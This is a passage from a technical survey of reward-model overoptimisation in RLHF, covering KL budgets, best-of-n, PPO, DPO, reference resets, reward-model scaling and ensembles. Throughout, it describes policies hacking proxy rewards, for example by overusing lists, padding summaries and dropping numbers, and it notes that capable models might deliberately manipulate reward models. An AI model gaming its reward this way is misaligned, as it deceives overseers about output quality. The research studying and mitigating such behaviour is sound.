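The fraction is the probability that response i ranks highest in a random group of n, meaning the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their best-of-n curves, which let them calculate results for every value of n from one set of scored responses. With reinforcement learning, the developer has to score new responses as training proceeds, because the policy soon gives answers that a sample from the reference policy would rarely contain.

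Khalaf and colleagues use the same idea to choose n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which average gold reward stops rising. It does not need KL, but it does need gold scores for a calibration sample, which they suggest getting from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use.

One of their experiments shows why a KL threshold cannot replace that calibration. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with gold reward except among the responses it ranked highest, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. If this faulty region is the top 5%, best-of-n picks from it half the time at n = 14, a KL of 1.7 nats. If it is the top 0.1%, best-of-n reaches that rate at n of about 693, a KL of 5.5 nats. At 3 nats, best-of-n would usually pick from the faulty region in the first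 case and rarely in the second.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies how to set a KL budget in advance and relates the best budget to the amount of preference data, but in its experiments, n is still chosen for each reward model by finding the highest measured gold reward.

### A reward model as the gold standard

All these curves depend on the choice of gold reward. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for the gold model and the proxies, and they warn that reward models may have correlated errors. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident language, a policy that learns to sound confident gains on both scores, and the gold curve keeps rising where human ratings might already have fallen. The gold model also gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike human labelers, and the setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what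 people actually want.

A riddle from the best-of-n samples illustrates the problem: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 gave the correct answer, a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, so the gold model correctly ranked it below the sponge. But best-of-30,000 gave an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

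The riddle also shows that the average curve is a poor guide to a single prompt. Gold reward for the riddle went up, down and up again as n increased. Gao and colleagues note that individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than the average does.

They mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings might give different trends. They saw visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser. But they expect their formulas could break down for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

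### Replications with open models

Other groups have since found the same rise and fall in gold reward with different models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the setup with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats.

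They had trouble seeing the decline under best-of-n when the proxy's training labels were all correct. The decline became clear when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. A flat peak would explain the difficulty, since gold reward at 8.4 nats in the earlier best-of-n example is still within 3% of its maximum.

Their PPO runs declined more visibly. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one overoptimised policy named the correct airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

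However, the KL values on Coste and colleagues' PPO plots are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Coste and colleagues used the squared estimator k2. If they applied it to whole responses, its average is at least half the square of the true KL, so a plotted value of 150 means a true KL of at most about 17 nats. If they applied it token by token, the plotted value could be higher or lower than the true KL. The replication therefore supports the shape of the curve but not any particular KL for the peak.

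Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty and grouped results from eight random seeds by KL. Beyond about 200 nats, average gold reward collapsed below zero, although it stayed positive at high KL for policies trained against reward models that had learned from fresh comparisons. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in gold reward for PPO with another family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that best-of-n performance also rises and then falls as n grows.

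The KL at which gold reward peaks in one run may still not carry over to the next. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in random seed. Under best-of-n, some led to overoptimisation and others did not. Performance on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones would, since the proxy with the highest validation loss was one of those that avoided it. A KL limit chosen for one of these proxies could therefore be too loose for another, or so tight that it stops optimisation while the answers are still improving.

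## Experiments that change the optimiser

At the same KL, a policy trained with one optimiser can be only partway through training while a policy trained with another is already badly overoptimised. The comparisons below mostly keep the preference data or the reward model fixed and change how the policy learns from it.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gain in gold reward, and that its gold reward also began to fall at a much larger KL. Their formula for best-of-n gives an upper bound on its KL, so the true difference was at least as large as the one they plotted.

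KL grows differently under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats, so going from the best of 1,000 to the best of 2,000 raises KL from 5.9 to 6.6 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, so without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run at 5 nats after 1,000 steps would be at about 20 nats after 2,000.

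Under the fitted curves, gold reward can peak at a much higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. In the earlier best-of-n example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, it peaked at 6.25 nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, gold reward under reinforcement learning is still rising at 6.25 nats, where it has reached 88% of its maximum, and it peaks at about 20 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples per prompt to reach 20 nats, and its gold reward would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.47.

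Only the ratio of a to b determines where the reinforcement-learning curve peaks. The heights in this example are unrealistic, because with a = 1 for both methods reinforcement learning earns more gold reward at every KL. Multiplying its two coefficients by 0.75 leaves the peak at 20 nats and gives a pair of curves closer to what Gao and colleagues saw:

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Gold reward, reinforcement learning (a = 0.75, b = 0.3) |
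|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.34 |

Here reinforcement learning needs 6.25 nats to reach a gold reward of 1.19, while best-of-n needs 3.8. A developer who applied the best-of-n KL limit to reinforcement learning would therefore stop too early, but applying the reinforcement learning limit to best-of-n would do much more damage.

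### Where the extra KL goes

Splitting KL into two parts helps to explain the difference. Let r be the proxy reward of a response. The chain rule for KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(r) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid r) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid r)\big)\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of proxy scores has shifted, and the second measures how much the relative probabilities of responses with the same score have changed. Best-of-n selects responses only by score, so its second term is zero. Reinforcement learning uses a limited number of samples to adjust weights that affect every response, and it changes a lot of wording that has no effect on the proxy score.

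Suppose a policy has the same distribution of proxy scores as best-of-1,000 but chooses less randomly between equally good words. In the earlier example, that difference alone added 17 nats over 300 tokens. The policy's KL is then about 23 nats instead of 5.9, while its average proxy reward is the same. If the equally scored responses are also equally good, its gold reward is the same too.

This suggests comparing the two methods at equal proxy reward instead. When Gao and colleagues did so, the curves looked much more alike but still did not coincide. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. The way reinforcement learning shifted probability among responses with the same proxy score may therefore have lowered quality at first and raised it later. Differences in how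 the two policies' proxy scores were distributed around the same average could also produce a similar pattern.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each token, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Across a range of penalty strengths, the two algorithms reached very similar reward-model scores at each KL, and the remaining differences looked like noise. These scores are proxy rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gold rewards also matched.

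### The KL penalty as early stopping

A KL penalty also changes the optimiser, since it alters the direction of every update. Gao and colleagues tested several values of beta with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a strong penalty, KL and gold reward levelled off together during training. But at any given KL, gold reward was the same for every beta they tested.

If that holds in general, a developer would not need the KL penalty. An unpenalised run passes through every KL that a penalised run reaches, so stopping it at the right point would give equally good answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws this conclusion and describes early stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit form of KL regularisation.

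Proxy reward, by contrast, was higher in the penalised policies at a given KL. This makes sense, because a penalty discourages changes that increase KL without increasing proxy reward. Gold reward was not measurably higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Of two policies with equal KL and equal gold reward, the penalised one had therefore hacked the proxy more, and KL did not predict the difference.

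*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the theoretical point that a penalty amounts to a limit on how far the policy may move, and that training still maximises the same flawed proxy within that limit. It argues for correcting the reward instead.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also discourages the policy from moving far from a very recent version of itself, which makes its distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

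A later experiment points the other way. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers against reference answers. They stopped every run early, choosing the stopping point by its win rate during training:

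| Model size | SFT model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The last two columns show that the penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, so it did something that early stopping could not. The smallest model gained nothing without the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues tried between two and five values of beta for each model and reported the best, which slightly favours the penalised runs when the measurements are noisy. They also did not compare the policies at equal KL. Still, the penalty helped at all three model sizes, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

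The training algorithm may explain the conflict. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with a single update per batch of responses, so their unpenalised runs lacked PPO's limit on how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues' experiments always had that limit, so an explicit KL penalty may have added little. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the early-stopping result holds for well-tuned PPO but not for reinforcement learning in general.

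### Direct alignment

Direct alignment methods need neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the policy, yet they overoptimise as well. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two relatives, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). For each pair of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, all three compute the margin

$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

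and minimise a loss that depends only on u. DPO's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's is max(0, 1 − u), which stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO's is $(u - 1)^2$, which also pushes back when the margin exceeds 1.

All three losses produced the rise and fall in win rate described earlier. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same beta and overoptimised less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, so small differences between neighbouring values of beta may be noise. But the rise and fall recurred across methods and model sizes, and also appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data.

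Memorising repeated data cannot explain the decline, because the weakly penalised runs that peaked a quarter of the way through the data had by then seen only about 23,000 of the 92,000 comparisons, each once.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which constrains the difference between the two responses' log ratios but not their individual values. With a beta of 0.05, IPO's target for this difference is 20 nats. Log ratios of +10 and −10 meet the target, but so do −5 and −25. In the second case, both responses are less likely than under the reference policy, and the lost probability must go to responses outside the data, about which the preferences contain no information.

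Their simplest example has three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons of the first two. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two log ratios are equal. If the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two has a KL of 0.01 nats, while one that almost always gives the third has a KL of about 4.6 nats. Both keep the first two log ratios equal, so they have the same loss at any value of beta. In direct alignment, beta therefore does not fix the KL the way it does at the optimum of the RLHF objective.

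They also tried the three methods on a small artificial task with a single preference pair. Each method moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability quite differently from one another, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

Preferred responses become less likely during direct alignment in language models too. The SFT model had learned to imitate the preferred summaries, so the average fall in their log-probability approximates the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This fall is not necessarily a fault, because the policy cannot improve without moving away from the reference policy. Win rates again rose and then fell when plotted against the square root of this reversed KL.

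KL was at least more informative than the usual training statistics. Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relationship with the loss or with the policy's accuracy in classifying preferred and rejected responses.

A policy with a low KL could still have learned shortcuts. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its log ratio. Length explained more of the variation in runs with a small KL budget, and more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Length may still have changed only modestly in the small-budget runs, but it accounted for a larger share of the policy's change. Adding a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model shifted the curve of win rate against KL, but win rate still declined, and results at low KL were worse.

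### Online and offline training at equal KL

DPO and related methods usually train offline on a fixed set of responses. An online version samples new pairs from the current policy and uses a preference model to choose the better response. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both versions in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, so that only the source of the responses differed.

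An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabelled four open datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. The policies had 770 million parameters. Offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs, while online policies were trained using a 770-million-parameter proxy that had learned from the same pairs. Gold reward was a policy's win rate against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts, as judged by the 11-billion-parameter model.

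Both the online and offline policies improved and then declined as KL grew. At equal KL, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so tuning probably did not favour the online policies.

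Access to a wider range of responses does not explain the gap between online and offline training. One experiment used a record of every pair that an online run generated, together with the proxy's labels. Offline training on this record in its original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When the record was shuffled first, the results were little better than those of ordinary offline training on most datasets, with the chat data a probable exception. So even with the same responses, labels and loss function, policies at the same KL differed in quality because they had seen the data in a different order.

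Better responses did not help offline training either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they were closer to what the policy produced at the start of training.

The size of the gap also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues tried a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignore the worse one. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled record matched online training over the KLs that these runs reached. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The 770-million and 3-billion-parameter policies reached their best win rates at similar KLs, which agrees loosely with Gao and colleagues'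 finding that policy size barely changes the KL at which performance peaks. The agreement is only loose because each size had its own SFT model as the reference.

One likely reason for the gap is that KL is an average over the policy's own responses, while an offline loss is computed only on a fixed dataset. If training moves probability to responses outside that dataset, KL rises and the loss does not correct it. An online method samples and scores such responses, so it can at least correct those with a low proxy score. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) introduces HyPO, a hybrid method based on a similar idea. HyPO learns preferences from fixed pairs but controls KL with fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, and it outperformed DPO.

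Online training is still exposed to errors in the proxy. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy's accuracy on the online policy's responses fell during training, as the usual argument for monitoring KL predicts. Online training also doesn't always perform best. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows theoretically that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others, depending on which preferences the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

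### Reference resets

In every comparison so far the reference policy stayed fixed. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with the current policy every 200 steps while training models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model stayed the same throughout, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries according to the gold model:

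| Model | SFT model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B by 16 percentage points, well above that of the larger Pythia model with a fixed reference. Qwen 1.5B did not benefit, perhaps because it was already doing well. Resets also made little difference to DPO.

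The obvious explanation is that resets simply weaken the penalty. Each stage multiplies the probability of a response by the exponential of its reward over beta, so after k stages the optimal policy is

$$\pi^{(k)}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty of beta/k towards the original model. In the two-answer example, the first stage raises the probability of the favoured answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second raises it to 0.988. A single run with half the beta would also end at 0.988.

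In actual training, resetting the reference policy did better than lowering beta. Five stages with a beta of 0.3 should be equivalent to one run with a beta of 0.06, but when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on Pythia 1B, proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps and gold reward was much higher with resets. When they plotted gold reward against KL from the original model, no fixed beta they tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched the runs with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering beta in stages, to beta/2, beta/3 and so on, did better than a fixed beta but worse than resets.

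In theory, then, the two procedures should end at the same policy, but the trained policies differed in quality at the same KL from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long stages, which let the policy settle where the gradient norm is small and the reward model is more accurate. Longer stages did generally give more gold reward at each KL, though they needed many more training steps.

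It is unclear how far the benefit extends. In the single-run ablation from 2025, replacing the reference policy partway through PPO training also raised the win rate, but both results come from summarisation. On AlpacaFarm, resets beat the ordinary penalty for one of the three model sizes (17.4% against 16.9%) and did worse for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets beat the ordinary penalty in only one of three repetitions.

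### KL from the original model after a reset

After a reset, the KL in the penalty starts again from zero and measures only how far the policy has moved during the current stage. Nothing in the objective then limits the policy's distance from the SFT model.

That distance can become large while the logged KL stays small. If proxy rewards are normally distributed and each stage reaches its optimum, every stage shifts the average reward by the same amount, and the total KL from the original model grows with the square of the number of stages. After five stages of 2 nats each, the policy is 50 nats from the SFT model, but the logged KL is still only 2 nats. KLs from separate stages do not add up to the total, so a developer who wants the total has to keep the original model and compute it directly.

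The square-root bound also depends on the reference policy. If a developer has estimated the spread of the proxy's errors on the SFT model's responses, the KL in the bound is the full 50 nats. With 2 nats, the bound limits only the overestimate added in the latest stage, and it requires the spread of the errors on the current reference policy's responses.

The usual reason for monitoring KL applies to distance from the original SFT model, because the reward model was trained most thoroughly on that model's responses. But a KL limit taken from runs with a fixed reference may be too strict for runs that reset it. On the summarisation task, runs with resets had higher gold reward at the same distance from the SFT model, so such a limit could have stopped them while they were still ahead of the fixed-reference runs.

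Collecting new human feedback at each stage changes the relationship further. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning curve would imply if developers trained a fresh reward model in each of k rounds. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that d, the square root of KL, adds up across rounds. The gold reward at a total distance d is then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

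With k rounds, the peak in gold reward moves to k times its former d, and so to k² times its former KL. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, two rounds would move the peak from 20 to 80 nats and double the gold reward at the peak. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, and it does not apply to resets that keep the old reward model.

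## Experiments that change the reward model

The KL at which gold reward peaks depends heavily on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the peak moved when they changed only the size of the reward model, but stayed at almost the same KL when they changed only the size of the policy. A KL limit found with one reward model may therefore be wrong for another, even if the policy, the prompts and the optimiser stay the same.

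### Reward-model size

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, they fit every gold-reward curve, d(a − b log d), with the same value of a. As the proxies grew, b fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gold reward therefore peaked later and declined more slowly with larger proxies.

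A modest fall in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, for illustration:

| b | Gold reward at 1 nat | Gold reward at 20 nats | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.46 | 106 | 3.09 |

A limit of 20 nats stops the policy at its maximum gold reward when b is 0.4. When b is 0.5, the policy has already lost 18% of its maximum by 20 nats, and when b is 0.3, it has reached only 80% of its maximum. The three curves meet at 1 nat because log d is zero there, so an early gold evaluation could look the same for a proxy whose gold reward peaks at 7 nats and one whose gold reward is still rising at 100.

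For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, and b again fell. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that larger reward models get steadily better at scoring unfamiliar responses.

### Number of comparisons

With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

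Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting preferences, and optimising against them produced little gold reward. To check whether the small datasets had simply provided too few training steps, Gao and colleagues went through the same data four times instead of once. This made no difference to gold reward, while four times as much data gave a much better result. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to improve clearly on chance. That contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, so it may be specific to this setup.

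A reward model improves with both size and training data, so its loss on held-out comparisons might capture the effects of both. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this. Proxies with similar validation loss gave similar gold reward under best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Most of the paper's data points were averages over several random seeds, so the pattern may be weaker for a single reward model.

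### A ceiling set by the preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three researchers at MIT, gives a formula for how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The developer has the results of M comparisons, chosen without knowing the gold rewards or the prompt, and a reference policy that takes no account of gold reward. For any policy within K nats of the reference policy on average, the expected gain in gold reward is then

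$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part is the square-root bound, and the M part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable response in the data, and the expected maximum of m normal variables is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean.

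If p is 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 2.3σ, and increasing KL beyond 2.6 nats does not raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ and stops rising with KL at 8.7 nats. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by about 85%.

The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM), so the budget can rise by about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. For best-of-n, whose KL is roughly log n − 1, this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

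They also prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling. Their construction uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. It then picks the highest-ranked suitable response that the KL budget allows. Because log √(2M) is half of log(2M), the guaranteed gain is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2 when the amount of data is the limit. Random label errors do not change this result once the dataset is large enough.

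The ceiling levels off as KL grows but does not fall. The construction uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward for every policy, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers expected gold reward. It can decline only if the reward model predicts gold reward from the data less well than the ideal proxy would. The formula therefore estimates when further optimisation stops helping, but not when it starts to reduce gold reward.

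It is also hard to quantify. Nobody has measured p for real preference data, and a tenfold change in p shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. The budget assumes an efficient optimiser, but PPO uses a lot of KL on changes that do not affect reward, so a budget of 8.7 nats could stop a PPO run far too early.

### Testing the ceiling

The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers took 1,000 user prompts from Arena, a chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from the reference policy, and paired them up to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set.

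They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8 nats. They repeated the measurement after reweighting the same responses to approximate the optimal KL-penalised policy. In further runs, they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

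They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results of ten proxies, trying four functions f. The table gives R², the share of variation that each fit explains, for four of the ten settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
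| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M over log M. For the smallest proxy, the results barely separate the two, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise.

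The larger datasets also had more varied prompts and meant longer training, either of which may explain part of the improvement. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Training used 600 comparisons per update, so the proxy received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The smooth fit down to 600 comparisons still suggests that Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 is not universal.

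None of these tests involved training a policy, since both methods only select among or reweight responses from the reference policy. It is not yet known whether the same law describes reinforcement learning, which can produce responses that 8,192 samples would never contain.

### Ensembles

Another way to change the reward is to combine several reward models. If one model overrates a bad response and the others do not, combining their scores can remove the incentive to produce it. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed: the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance.

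Rewards are easy to compare at equal KL in best-of-n because the KL formula depends only on n. At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, selecting with ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies gave about 30% more gold reward than selecting with single proxies, on average. With 25% of the training labels flipped, the advantage was about 75%. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation at any n. Averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, since one very high score can still raise the average.

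Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a beta of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy needed a beta of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and ended with clearly lower gold reward. With noisy labels, the disagreement among the five members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some members overrated.

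These gains added to those from larger proxy reward models and more data. Ensembles of four or five members worked about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences instead of synthetic labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But in best-of-16 sampling on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, two models from different pretraining runs selected different responses more than half the time.

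Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. For Reddit summaries under best-of-n with the largest proxies, the mean of five separately pretrained members beat the SFT model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. An even larger T5 reward model judged the summaries.

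In their reinforcement learning experiments, Coste and colleagues measured gold reward and KL over the course of a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy partway through training may have less reward than longer training could have reached at the same KL, so they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each value of beta. Separately pretrained ensembles again gave the best combination of gold reward and KL, followed by ensembles with shared pretraining.

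In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, gold reward fell at high KL in many runs even as the training objective improved. This was most common with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest models. But the gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When they used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead, they found more hacking, with win rates falling as KL rose.

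### Errors that all members share

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several hacks of this kind. On the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduces the opportunities for factual errors.

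Such shifts can occur at a small KL. If the reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, raising the share to 50% takes as little as 0.61 nats. Disagreement among the ensemble members would not reveal the shift either, because they all score lists higher. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but that far from this boundary the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

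Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three combination rules from a single formula. It treats the reward of a response as uncertain and imagines an adversary who picks a worse distribution of rewards, at a cost of beta per nat of KL from the original. For m ensemble members with scores $r_i$, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

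With a large beta this approaches the mean, and with a small beta the lowest score. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste and colleagues' variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Take five members, of which four score a response 2 and one scores it −1, so that the mean is 1.4:

| Beta | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
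| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

If all five members wrongly score the response 2, every rule gives 2 at every beta.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same beta for the adversary and the KL penalty, so that a policy with more freedom to move is scored more cautiously. This agrees with Coste and colleagues' finding that the cautious rules helped most when the KL penalty was small, although a strong penalty also leaves less overoptimisation to prevent. The suggested λ is less convincing. At a beta of 0.01 it would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got good results with values such as 0.1 and 0.5. With so large a λ, the variance rule can give a score far below that of any member, as the last row of the table shows. The variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and does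 not test the formula in training.

### A pessimistic reward model

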